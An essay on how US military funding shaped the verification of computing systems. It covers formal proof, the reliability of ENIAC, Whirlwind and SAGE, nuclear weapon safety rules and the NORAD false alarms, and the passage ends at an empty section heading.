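# How military sponsorship shaped which properties of computing systems got verified

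## Who decides which properties of a computer system get checked

Verification means checking that a system has a stated property, such as that it adds correctly or that no user can read a file above their clearance. Engineers do this by testing the system, by analysing its design and code, or by mathematical proof. The work is slow and expensive, and the armed forces, especially those of the United States, have paid for much of it since the first electronic computers.

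*The World in a Machine* (2000), by the historian of computing Paul Edwards, recounts that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania designed ENIAC, the main American computer project of the Second World War, for an Army proving ground that had fallen far behind with its ballistics tables. His earlier book *The Closed World* (1996) calls the American armed forces the most important driver of digital computing from the early 1940s to the early 1960s. In a chapter excerpted on the podcast The Cache Flush (2023), Edwards cites Kenneth Flamm's estimate that in 1950 the federal government, mostly through military agencies, was spending 15 to 20 million dollars a year on computer research, while industry was spending less than 5 million. Sponsors spending that much could clearly influence what computers were for. Whether they also influenced which properties of those computers were checked is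 a narrower question that depends on what checking involves.

### A door that opens for listed badges

A program that controls a locked door receives a number from a badge reader and releases the lock if the number is in a list. A property is a statement about the system's behaviour that can be true or false, such as "the door opens only for a listed badge". A specification is the written statement of what the system must do, which engineers check the system against. For this program it fits on one line: for every badge *b* and every list *L*, the door opens if *b* is in *L*, and otherwise stays shut.

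One way to check the program is to try badges and see whether the door opens. If badge numbers have four digits, there are only 10,000 of them, and a tester could try them all against today's list. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, a remark quoted in University of Washington (2014) course slides. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, as Dijkstra also did, that testing can rule out bugs when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. But the list changes as people join and leave. Each of the 10,000 numbers is either on it or off it, so there are 2^10,000 possible lists, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

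A proof covers every badge and every list at once. Let *b* be any badge and *L* any list. The program releases the lock at only one point, directly after finding an entry in *L* that equals *b*. So if the door opens, *b* is on the list. Conversely, the program checks the entries in order and stops only at a match or at the end, so if *b* is on the list, the program will reach it and open the door. When engineers write such an argument in a formal logic, usually with software checking every step, they call it formal verification. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes formal methods as the gold standard for this kind of work. One of its sample properties, that a system executes commands only for entities it has already authorised, is close to the badge rule.

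Suppose a fire breaks out while a visitor without a listed badge is behind the door. The door stays shut, but the program is still correct and the proof still valid, because the specification includes nothing about fire alarms. The National Academies give a similar example from software. If the specification requires a service to take a line of input and execute it, engineers can produce good evidence that the service will execute any input, but no evidence about whether it should execute that input.

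If the specification also requires the lock to release whenever the fire alarm sounds, a thief can get in by setting off the alarm, and the door no longer opens only for a listed badge. A warehouse owner worried about theft and a fire inspector would write different specifications for the same door, and a mathematician could prove a program correct against either.

The proof above is a code proof, which shows that the program meets its specification. A design proof shows that the specification satisfies a more general model of what the owner wants, for example that nobody enters a room above their clearance. A system can have either proof without the other. With only a design proof, the program may still break the rules in its specification. Both kinds of proof rest on assumptions about things outside them, here that the reader reports the right number and that the lock responds correctly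 to the program.

Confidentiality means no unauthorised disclosure (a stranger cannot read the badge list). Integrity means no unauthorised alteration (a stranger cannot add a badge to the list). Availability means the system is ready for use when needed. Reliability means it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means it maintains its performance when conditions change, even to ones nobody intended. Assurance is the evidence that justifies confidence in any of these properties.

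### Why nobody can test everything

Real systems contain many more decisions than the door program. Each point where a program can go one way or another may double the number of paths through it. Sixty such points in a row give 2^60 paths, over a billion billion, and a machine running a million tests a second would need about 36,500 years to try them all. According to the National Academies, the number of paths generally grows at least exponentially with the size of the code, and loops can make it unlimited. Testers therefore run only some of the possible tests, often chosen so that every line or every branch runs at least once. Even so, software in use often has defects in lines that were tested, because no test ran those lines in the way that exposes the fault.

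In their history of American computer security, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and the logician Garrel Pottinger report that a Pentagon task force had concluded by 1970 that operating systems were too large and complex to test under every condition that might arise.

Engineers can use physics to fill the gaps between tests of a bridge. If it carries forty tonnes, it will carry thirty. Software allows much less of this. Rebecca Slayton, whose book *Arguments that Count* (2013) follows physicists and computer scientists through six decades of dispute over missile defence, attributes the difference to what the software engineer Fred Brooks called "arbitrary complexity". Her article for the Federation of American Scientists, *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* (2014), explains that programs have to fit the equipment and human institutions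 around them, which follow no general law that would predict how an untested case will go. In 2007 six F-22 fighters flew from Hawaii to Japan for the first time, and their computers crashed as they crossed the International Date Line. The pilots lost navigation, fuel information and much of their communications, and followed tanker aircraft home in clear weather. Engineers fixed the fault within 48 hours, but it had taken a flight across the date line to reveal it.

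With proof, nobody has to choose which inputs to test, but someone still has to decide which properties justify the considerable effort of proving them. The National Academies note that working out the model and the properties to check can be as complicated as writing the code, and that few engineers have the training. Whoever pays for the work has an obvious say in which properties are chosen.

### Four channels of influence

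A sponsor's most direct way to decide which properties get checked is to buy systems. A buyer can write a property into a contract and refuse delivery without evidence for it, and suppliers may start work because they expect orders. IBM developed its first production computer, the 701, at its own expense, but it already held letters of intent from 18 Defense Department customers, according to the passages from Edwards that The Cache Flush read out. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the American military as the world's most important single customer for computers from the 1940s onward. By the mid-1990s the Defense Department had more than two million computers.

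Research grants act earlier and less directly, because they help determine which tools exist and how many people can use them. In the 1970s several government agencies responsible for secure computing gave grants to SRI International, a research institute in California, whose staff became the leading American group in applying formal verification to security. According to Edwards, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), provided as much as 80 per cent of yearly funding for artificial intelligence for over two decades. A grant of this kind may influence which properties get checked without naming any, because the people who could verify them have spent ten years on problems that interest the funder.

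Certification standards set out the evidence a product needs before an official body will approve it. At a conference in 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified American communications, said that the "appropriate authority" would have to approve the software guarding a shared computer. He advised designers to keep the critical code small so that they could demonstrate its security to that authority. The Defense Department later published criteria for such approval in the Orange Book. Standards can have influence well beyond the sponsor's own purchases. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, France and Britain all wrote their own versions.

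Secrecy and export rules mainly limit who may see a method, use it or sell it abroad, so a sponsor can obstruct a kind of verification while paying for it. The United States placed some automated theorem provers, programs that construct or check mathematical proofs, under export control as auxiliary military equipment. Researchers with NSA grants for computer security could not openly name their funder. Stephen Walker, who had directed information systems policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, complained that officials had "submerged" the officially endorsed proof tools by restricting who could see or use them.

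### What sponsors fear, and other explanations

The hypothesis is that, among the properties engineers could check, most effort goes to those whose failure would hurt the sponsor, while properties whose failure would hurt somebody else, or which the sponsor never thought of, tend to go unchecked. An example from MacKenzie and Pottinger fits this. The defence sector used "security" chiefly to mean confidentiality, whereas banks cared more about integrity, since an altered balance is a more obvious danger to them than a leaked one. Military-funded researchers had produced a mathematical model of integrity in the early 1970s, so the armed forces had access to the idea, but it never had the same prominence there. Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* makes a comparable case about American oceanography, where, according to the BJPS Review of Books, the Navy's interests came to shape the field's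 priorities.

Much the same pattern could arise if some properties were easier to verify than others. "The door opens only for a listed badge" translates directly into logic, unlike "The night guard will understand the alarm panel." Some proofs were also infeasible even when sponsors wanted them. A 1979 proposal for what became the Orange Book included code proof at its upper levels, but the final version of 1985 required only design proof, because code proof had turned out to be impractical for programs of the necessary size. If ease of verification explains most of the record, sponsors with different fears should have ended up with much the same list of verified properties.

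Another view is that markets decide which properties get checked. The Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s developing a high-security system for its VAX computers and tested it successfully with outside users, then cancelled it because the manager responsible saw too few buyers. Government agencies had said they needed such systems, but one participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies would imply strong security requirements in their requests for proposals and then waive or weaken them. On this view, a sponsor's fear matters only to the extent that it leads to orders, and a sponsor may be sincerely afraid of something and still buy the cheaper product.

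Researchers may also influence their funders. Edwards uses the term "mutual orientation" for influence in both directions. Scientists and engineers pointed their military sponsors towards new techniques, and the agencies pointed their grantees towards military applications. One of Edwards's examples is Whirlwind, a computer that Jay Forrester's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began as the controller for a Navy flight simulator. Edwards told a museum audience that Forrester sought new sponsors and new justifications when the Navy was losing interest in 1948 and 1949 (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998, *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes*). By then the group had drawn up a 15-year, two-billion-dollar plan for digital computers in military operations. In a case like this, the researchers helped shape what their sponsor feared.

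The advisers' training may also matter. Slayton's *Disciplining Technopolitics*, on the missile defence debate of the 1980s, contrasts physicists, who analysed idealised systems, with computer experts, who analysed complex and faulty ones. A sponsor who listens mainly to physicists may therefore be slow to recognise the dangers of software.

Edwards adds that mutual orientation mostly produced "general directions rather than precise goals", and that the link between funding and military usefulness was often very loose. If that was also true of verification, military money could explain the growth of whole fields around reliable or secure computers without explaining why people in those fields proved one property and not another.

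## Reliability in ENIAC, Whirlwind and SAGE

A firing table lists how far to raise a gun's barrel to hit a target at a given distance, with corrections for wind, air temperature and other conditions. The shell's path has to be calculated for each combination, and the Army commissioned ENIAC to speed up these calculations. A history by U.S. Army Ordnance (1961) credits Captain Herman Goldstine, the Army's resident supervisor, with highly detailed oversight and much of the mathematics.

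ENIAC contained almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, which controlled electric currents and had heated filaments that burned out much like those in light bulbs. If the average tube had lasted 1,000 hours, one would have failed about every three minutes. The U.S. Army Medical Department's training text *Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer* multiplies the number of tubes by 100,000 pulses a second to get 1.7 billion chances of failure every second.

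ENIAC's chief engineer, J. Presper Eckert, knew that tubes tend to fail early or late in their lives. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert*, he therefore used only tubes that had already run for a while, and ran them at about a quarter of their normal voltage to keep them cooler. He also divided the machine into units that technicians could swap. The engineers preferred to leave the power on, because warming up and cooling down broke more tubes than steady running did.

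ENIAC still lost a tube every day or two, though the maintenance team learned to fix a fault in 15 minutes, according to the Computer History Museum's *ENIAC tube change*. With 18,000 tubes, that is one failure for every 50 to 100 years of tube operation. This was reliable enough for firing tables, because gunners would use the numbers long after the machine had produced them, which left time to replace a tube and rerun a doubtful case.

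### A computer that could not stop for repairs

Unlike ENIAC's engineers, Whirlwind's could not tolerate delays. Robert Everett, one of the project's leaders, noted in *The Whirlwind I computer* that the Navy's flight simulator had to work in real time. A real-time computer has to produce each answer before the situation changes. If a trainee pilot pulls the stick and the simulated aircraft responds two seconds late, the response is wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

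The Office of Naval Research paid for Whirlwind's construction. As its enthusiasm faded, a panel of the military's Research and Development Board reviewed the country's digital computers, and Whirlwind's staff complained in *Discussion of the Comments on Project Whirlwind* that the panel had treated their project "extremely" unfavourably. Air defence offered Whirlwind a new purpose. The Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, and in December 1950 the Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study how to stop bombers. *The Birth of SAGE*, Richard McMullen's history for the Air Defense Command, recounts that the study group proposed using Whirlwind to test automated air defence with 10 to 15 radars around Cape Cod. In September 1951 the Air Force gave MIT a contract for the research, and MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory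 to carry it out.

The computer now had to follow aircraft on radar and help direct fighters towards them. A bomber flying at 500 miles an hour covers 125 miles in the 15 minutes that ENIAC's staff needed to change a tube.

The Whirlwind engineers were already working on reliability before air defence made it more urgent. *Project Whirlwind Summary Report No. 22* (MIT Servomechanisms Laboratory, 1950), written for the Navy in early 1950, before Vandenberg's request, has separate sections on checking, tube life and the replacement of components. The Air Force therefore took over a group that already knew how to keep a large computer running. An earlier military task, building a simulator for the Navy, had led the group to this work.

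### Finding weak parts before they fail

Whirlwind's engineers could not prevent tubes from ageing, but they could find the ones close to failing by using a method called marginal checking. They changed the supply voltage to one small part of the computer while it ran a test program. A healthy circuit keeps working through a large change, while an ageing one fails at a smaller change, even though it may still work perfectly at the normal voltage.

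Daggett and Rich (1953) described the daily routine in *Diagnostic Programs and Marginal Checking in Whirlwind I Computer*. The engineers divided the machine into about 200 sections. For each section they set a voltage change 10 per cent smaller than the largest one its circuits could tolerate. If a circuit failed at 40 volts from normal, for example, the test would move the voltage by 36. Automatic equipment then tested each section in turn. If an alarm stopped the computer, a technician measured the new failure point, wrote it down and reset the test to 10 per cent below it. Staff repaired the worst circuits in a weekly maintenance period. In December 1952 the margin on one line had shrunk to 12 volts, which the engineers considered dangerous. They replaced two tubes, and the original margin returned.

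The method also exposed faults that tests of separate parts had missed. One electronic switch passed exhaustive bench tests but showed low margins once installed in the computer, and it failed several times within a week. The engineers replaced its circuits with a wide-margin design, which ran for about six months without failure.

Marginal checking worked because most tubes and circuits deteriorate gradually, so a voltage test could give engineers some warning of a failure. It could not predict a sudden short circuit or broken connection. To detect those, Whirlwind had eight kinds of built-in alarm, one of which sent each transferred number back along a second path and compared the two copies. Intermittent faults were the hardest to find. Technicians tapped suspect tubes while the running program produced a sound through a loudspeaker, and listened for an interruption.

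Daggett and Rich reported that marginal checking "vastly reduces the machine failure rate", but added that its effectiveness was difficult to measure while staff kept installing new equipment. Marginal checking also tested only the hardware, so a computer could pass with excellent margins while running a program that had the wrong instructions for telling a bomber from an airliner.

Whirlwind's memory first used unreliable tubes that stored each digit as an electric charge. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the engineers replaced them in 1953 with magnetic cores. These are tiny rings, each magnetised in one of two directions to represent a 0 or a 1. A ring has no filament to burn out and keeps its direction without power.

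### Paired computers

The Air Force's production system was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of control centres that received radar data by telephone line. Air Defense Command first wanted three computers at each site, mainly so that a commander could observe 800 aircraft tracks at once. Lincoln Laboratory replied that the equipment for switching data among three machines would delay the programme by at least a year, and the two organisations settled on a pair at each site. McMullen gives the price as $11.8 million for a pair and $6.3 million for a single computer, so the Air Force agreed to pay roughly $250 million extra over the 46 centres then planned.

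According to MITRE, an engineering organisation founded to work on SAGE, each of the system's computers had 60,000 tubes, more than three times as many as ENIAC. Each centre had two computers, one directing the defence and the other ready to take over. IBM, which built them, says the second computer also let technicians do maintenance without shutting the centre down.

The control centres operated for about 25 years and were available 99.8 per cent of the time, or all but about 17.5 hours a year. Pairing computers makes such a figure much easier to reach. If each computer is down 4.5 per cent of the time, or 16 days a year, and the two fail independently, both will be down together only about 0.2 per cent of the time. This calculation does not cover causes that affect both machines, such as a power failure or a mistake in a program that both run.

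### Von Neumann's argument about voting

When two computers disagree, voting cannot settle the matter, so operators need alarms or other checks to tell which machine is wrong. With three computers, the majority can decide. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) worked out how much majority voting improves reliability.

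Suppose three units each answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two units are wrong or if all three are. There are three ways to choose the two wrong units, and each has probability *p*²(1 − *p*). The probability that all three are wrong is *p*³. The total is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

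If *p* is 0.01, this is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, so three units that are each wrong once in 100 answers produce a majority that is wrong about once in 3,400.

However, something has to count the votes, and that device can fail too. Let ε be the probability that the voter gives the opposite of the majority's answer, and let *m* be the probability that the majority is wrong. The final answer is wrong if the voter works and the majority is wrong, or if the voter fails and the majority is right. This has probability (1 − ε)*m* + ε(1 − *m*), or ε + (1 − 2ε)*m*. With the same three units as before, the results are:

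| Voter's probability of error | Final probability of error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000298 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000398 |
| 0.001 | 0.001297 |
| 0.01 | 0.010292 |

In the last row, the voter is as unreliable as each unit, and the arrangement is slightly less reliable than one unit alone. Von Neumann concluded that a system of this kind cannot be more reliable than its last component.

A computer performs long chains of operations, so errors can also build up from one step to the next. Von Neumann considered taking a vote after every step. If ε is one sixth or more, errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss. Below that limit, the error rate can settle at a stable level; at an ε of 0.08, about one answer in ten is wrong however long the chain. His proof for networks of any design required much better components, with ε below 0.0073. He called the procedure impractical because it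 roughly tripled the number of components for every additional step, so a chain of ten steps would need about 59,000.

Von Neumann instead proposed replacing each wire with a bundle of many wires, and reading the bundle as "yes" when nearly all of them carried a signal. No single component then produces the final answer. If the components are good enough, wider bundles can make the probability of error as small as desired. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was still unhappy, because the argument required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. The argument also assumed that components fail independently, though von Neumann thought it more realistic that one failure would affect the chance of another.

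It is uncertain whether the armed forces paid for von Neumann's work on reliability. He presented his argument in lectures at the invitation of the California Institute of Technology and named no military sponsor. He thanked the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann for discussions in 1951, when they were at the University of Illinois. In recollections quoted in *Reliable organization of unreliable* (2012), Gell-Mann described a project there that hired von Neumann as a consultant for one day, but did not say who funded it. Military demand clearly supported marginal checking and SAGE's paired computers, but its link to von Neumann's theory, the best-known theory of reliability from the same years, is much weaker.

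### Could SAGE stop an attack?

A bomber can jam a radar by transmitting noise on the radar's frequency, which hides the bomber's echo. It can also drop chaff, strips of metal that produce their own echoes. A SAGE computer could therefore work perfectly and still receive no useful data.

The system was meant to shoot down bombers, and its sponsors disagreed about how many would be enough. McMullen reports that a group of scientists who met in 1952 hoped for a defence that would destroy 60 to 70 per cent of attackers, while Vandenberg thought one that destroyed 25 per cent would be highly capable. In the early 1960s NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, estimated that the Soviet Union could send about 200 bombers over North America in a first attack. A defence that destroyed 70 per cent of them would still have let about 60 through.

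Lieutenant General Stanley Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's anti-aircraft forces, warned in 1955 that SAGE would be "dangerously sensitive" to jammed radars and disrupted communications. He had a stake in the matter, because the Air Force wanted SAGE to assign targets to his missile batteries and he wanted to keep control of them. But the Air Force's own flights soon gave his warning some support. In October 1956 and January 1957, aircraft of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, flew against the existing defences with new jammers and chaff. According to NORAD's history of the problem, they completely jammed radars and almost eliminated interceptions that depended on close control from the ground. No SAGE centre was operating yet, but SAGE would rely on many of the same kinds of radar.

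The commanders responsible for air defence feared jamming. Tests in 1958 showed that modifications to existing radars could counter it, and in May of that year General Earle Partridge, who led NORAD, wrote that further delay carried a risk "out of proportion" to the cost. But the money came slowly, and by the end of 1962 the Air Force had modified only 25 of the 135 height-finding radars in the programme and none of the 124 small radars meant to fill gaps in coverage. The Defense Department also refused to pay for directional antennas that would have protected the radio links to interceptors. This fits poorly with the idea that sponsors check whatever they fear most. Air defence had to compete for money with the bomber force, which many Air Force leaders considered the better protection, and by the early 1960s ballistic missiles were making defence against bombers seem less urgent.

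The schedule also left little time to find out whether SAGE worked before building more of it. In 1954 reviewers suggested completing the first five sectors and their control centre and testing them for a reasonable period before continuing. Air Defense Command rejected this because it wanted the whole network installed quickly. In late 1956 some Air Force officials argued for slowing production until the first centres had proved themselves, partly because the early computers could follow only 100 of the specified 400 aircraft tracks. Partridge wanted SAGE running as soon as possible "with whatever capacity it may enjoy". The first sector became operational in June 1958.

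Large tests against jamming came later, in 1961 and 1962, when the Strategic Air Command flew 12 missions of 30 to 40 aircraft against one SAGE region in a series called Deep River. According to NORAD's history, SAGE was practically 100 per cent effective at tracking a moderate-sized force at high altitude when there was no jamming. Moderate jamming and chaff impaired tracking slightly. Powerful jammers covering a wide band of frequencies impaired it seriously, and manoeuvring bombers made it worse. These missions were a much better way to learn about SAGE than testing the computer alone, but they involved far fewer bombers than the 200 NORAD expected, and the conclusions concerned surveillance rather than how many bombers interceptors would have destroyed.

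Partridge had also planned a live test of the whole continental defence for September 1959. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Is Only a Test*, his successor cancelled it days before it was due to start, and officials advised the intended participants to destroy all records. Annual exercises called Sky Shield followed from 1960. Governments grounded all other aircraft so that the attacking bombers could jam freely. Even so, NORAD's commanders had long complained that the Strategic Air Command's jammers, built for use against Soviet radars, were poorly matched to North American ones. Canadian air defence officers found that the bomber crews limited their jamming over Canada because they were reluctant to reveal what their equipment could do. Even a realistic exercise therefore might not show how the defence would perform against Soviet jammers and tactics.

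Les Earnest, an engineer who had worked on SAGE, later maintained that it was useless against jamming. Ed Thelen reports this claim in *Effectiveness Controversy* but complains that Earnest was never specific. Thelen's own explanation is that if automatic equipment rather than a trained person picked out aircraft from the radar signal, the system would have lost the human skill of finding a target among false echoes. One reply is that technicians at the radar stations were there to identify jamming and clear the picture before it reached the control centre. The Deep River results suggest that SAGE had some value against jamming, but that such technicians could not fully protect it.

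Partridge defended SAGE by arguing that even a degraded version would be a vast improvement on the manual system, in which people followed aircraft without a computer's help. Some evidence from the attacking side also favours the defenders. *Operation Sky Shield* (Johnson, 2025) finds that the exercises exposed weaknesses in the Strategic Air Command's high-altitude formations, and that the command changed its tactics in response, for example by sending bombers in singly at low altitude. The defences were evidently good enough to force this change on American bomber crews, though Soviet crews could have made the same change.

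*Failure or Success?*, a chapter in a book about the SAGE computer, reports that other admirers regard the programme as a good investment because of the technology it gave the computer industry. The Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* puts the programme's cost at more than $10 billion. Reliable computers and magnetic memory may have been worth a good part of that, but their value to industry did not depend on whether SAGE could stop Soviet bombers.

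## Control of nuclear weapons and false missile warnings

An air defence computer does harm mainly by failing to work, but a nuclear weapon can also do harm by working when nobody has ordered it to. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the weapons should always launch on a legitimate order and never without one. Deterrence depends on "always", because an enemy who expects a surprise attack to prevent retaliation may be tempted to try one. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes another political scientist, Scott Sagan, who thought American nuclear commands had been asked "to do the impossible".

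Suppose a signal must pass through a switch to arm a weapon, and the switch has a one in 1,000 chance of failing to close when ordered and the same chance of closing by accident. An engineer can put three such switches in a row, so that the signal passes only if all three close. If they fail independently, the chance of an accident falls to 0.001³, or one in a billion, but the chance that an ordered signal is blocked rises to 1 − 0.999³, or about three in 1,000. If the engineer instead puts the switches side by side, so that any one of them can pass the signal, the chance of an accident is about three in 1,000 and the chance that an ordered signal is blocked is one in a billion.

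| Arrangement | Fails when ordered | Operates by accident |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three in a row | about 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Three side by side | 1 in a billion | about 3 in 1,000 |

Better switches make a weapon both safer and more reliable. With any given switch, though, an extra barrier against accidents is also an extra thing that can fail in a war. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) claims, more optimistically, that none of its rules will make a weapon system less reliable. It generally treats the loss of an order to arm the weapon as a reliability problem, but treats the loss of an order to make it safe again as a safety problem.

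### Better parts for Minuteman

The Air Force deployed its first Minuteman missiles in 1962. Their solid fuel allowed a launch within minutes, but only if the guidance system was already running. The guidance computer therefore had to run continuously for long periods in an unattended silo.

If a guidance system has 10,000 parts, each of which fails on average once in 10 million hours, some part will fail about every 1,000 hours, or six weeks. In a force of 1,000 missiles, which the United States had by the late 1960s, 24 guidance systems would fail every day. If the parts were 100 times more reliable, the force would have one failure about every four days.

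To achieve an improvement of roughly that size, the Air Force ran a programme with Autonetics, which built the Minuteman guidance system. Suppliers ran large batches of transistors and other parts for long periods, examined the ones that failed, and changed the manufacturing step that had caused the fault. Eckert had kept weak tubes out of ENIAC by running them before he installed them, but the Minuteman programme went further by correcting how parts were made. Electronics makers could use the same methods on parts for other customers.

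An order may fail to get through to the missiles even when the system's parts are reliable. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a 2026 study of how the military tests its nuclear forces, reports that simulated Minuteman launches take place twice a year. But the performance figures are classified, and the study describes the overall probability of success as unknown.

### One chance in a billion

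American B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both spread radioactive material. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, issued new limits on the probability of accidental detonation. It was to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation, and no more than one in a million for each weapon exposed to abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire. The Department of the Air Force (2023) still uses both figures, and counts anything above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT as a nuclear yield. It also requires the chance of an inadvertent programmed launch to be less than one in a trillion over a ground-launched missile's lifetime.

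Earlier limits often left unclear whether "one in a million" applied to a single weapon or a whole weapon system, and to a year or a lifetime. This mattered because the United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons. If each had a one in a million chance of exploding by accident during its lifetime, the chance that at least one would do so was about 3 per cent. Under Walske's limit for normal conditions, that chance was about one in 33,000.

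No series of tests could confirm such a figure. If the probability of failure in each trial is *p*, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. An engineer would therefore need about three billion successful trials to be 95 per cent confident that *p* was below one in a billion.

Designers instead calculate the probability from the separate barriers, as in the example of the three switches. This calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, which von Neumann had already doubted for computers. A fire could melt all three switches at once. One response was to require a coded pattern of two kinds of pulse before the weapon will arm. Stray current from a burning cable might close a simple switch, but it is very unlikely to produce the right pattern. For example, 24 pulses can form nearly 17 million patterns.

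### Coded locks and the dispute over the zeros

Walske's limits concerned accidents, but a person might also use a weapon deliberately without permission. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Minuteman has a similar "enable device", which prevents a launch until the crew receives a code from higher command.

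The Department of the Air Force sets no numerical limit for this function. When analysts calculate the risk of an accident with an aircraft's weapons, they must assume the lock is already open. A designer therefore cannot use a good lock to compensate for a weak barrier against accidents.

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a prominent critic of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the Minuteman codes to eight zeros and kept them that way until 1977. He recalled a checklist on which crews had to confirm that nobody had dialled in any other digits. In a reply to Congress that became public in 2014, the Air Force said it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

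Blair relied largely on his own memory, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story. If he was right, civilian leaders had demanded a device to prevent unauthorized launches, and the command most worried that missiles might not launch when ordered had made it useless. Tests of the lock would not have revealed this, because a lock set to eight zeros still meets its specification by opening only for the right code, even if every launch crew knows it.

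### Checking that software does nothing else

In independent verification and validation, a contractor checks software that another organisation has written. Validation goes beyond the specification to check whether the program meets the user's needs. Accounts of the practice often begin with the Air Force's Atlas missile in the late 1950s. The main advantage of independent checking is that the checkers do not share the programmers' assumptions or their interest in finishing on time.

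For the most critical nuclear software, the Air Force requires a stricter procedure called nuclear safety cross-check analysis. The checkers must show that the program performs its authorised functions when authorised and does nothing else. Analytic Design Laboratories, a contractor that wanted to develop tools for this work, gave the example of a missile that must not launch without authorisation codes. A tester can easily enter the codes and see whether the launch begins. But confirming that nothing else can start a launch requires ruling out every other possibility, and engineers conventionally call such requirements untestable.

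The checkers also consider whether a programmer may have hidden a harmful function on purpose, whereas most software testers assume that mistakes are innocent. A saboteur who knew the tests could write harmful code that passed them, so the Department of the Air Force keeps the tests from the developers. The checkers must work for a different company or agency from the developer and write their own tests. They sign nondisclosure agreements, and the developer may not hire them for the same programme for at least three years. When they report a fault, they must not reveal how they found it. If the fault looks like sabotage, they report it directly to the Air Force's nuclear safety office.

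At the end, the checkers rebuild the program from its source code and compare it with the developers' delivered version bit by bit. This would expose anything added after the review. It could miss a corrupted compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, because the compiler might insert the same harmful code into both versions. Developers therefore have to buy such tools without letting the maker learn what they are for.

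Other rules deal with accidental faults. If a computer stored "safe" as 0 and "armed" as 1, a single memory error could turn one into the other. The Air Force requires longer patterns, chosen so that two wrong bits cannot turn one valid value into another. The program must not store the signal that begins the arming process in a usable form. It must assemble the signal after an operator acts and erase it after sending it. Launching or releasing the weapon requires two distinct human actions, but cancelling requires only one.

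War on the Rocks points out that nobody can check every combination of states that nuclear software might produce. The Air Force tries to reduce the problem by banning unused code and self-modifying programs. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* concludes from the same concern that nuclear command systems should exclude AI and other technologies that engineers cannot assure.

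According to the Air Force manual, the critical signals in a weapon system "flow from human intent". The checkers follow these signals from the operator's action to the weapon, but do not check whether the operator had a good reason to act. In 1979 and 1980, the computers that were supposed to give American commanders such reasons displayed false warnings of Soviet attacks.

### A simulated attack on live computers

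By then NORAD was responsible for warning of missiles as well as bombers. Satellites detected the heat of rocket engines, and radars then tracked the missiles. Because the two kinds of sensor detect different physical effects, the same false reading is unlikely to appear on both. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 conferences in 1979 at which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America, or about three every two weeks.

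On 9 November 1979 the displays showed an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts that the warning appeared at all four main command posts. Missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Officers realised the warning was false when they found that the satellites and radars had detected no launches.

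NORAD had been testing software on the computer system that handled real warnings, and data from a simulated attack had reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because NORAD could not explain how the simulation had passed into the live system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

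*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that NORAD had acquired a separate test centre for $16 million since the false alarm. GAO expected this to prevent a similar accident, but it also found deeper problems with the computers. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered NORAD to use a standard military model that was not designed for real-time work, the ability that had made Whirlwind valuable to air defence. Because the machines lacked capacity, NORAD had to postpone 49 requirements for missile warning. The Air Force had accepted this system, which GAO called deficient, two months before the false alarm.

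In a well-known story, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke at 3 a.m. to a call reporting a Soviet attack. He was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned the report was false. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Notes by Brzezinski's military assistant, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski described it.

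### The failed chip

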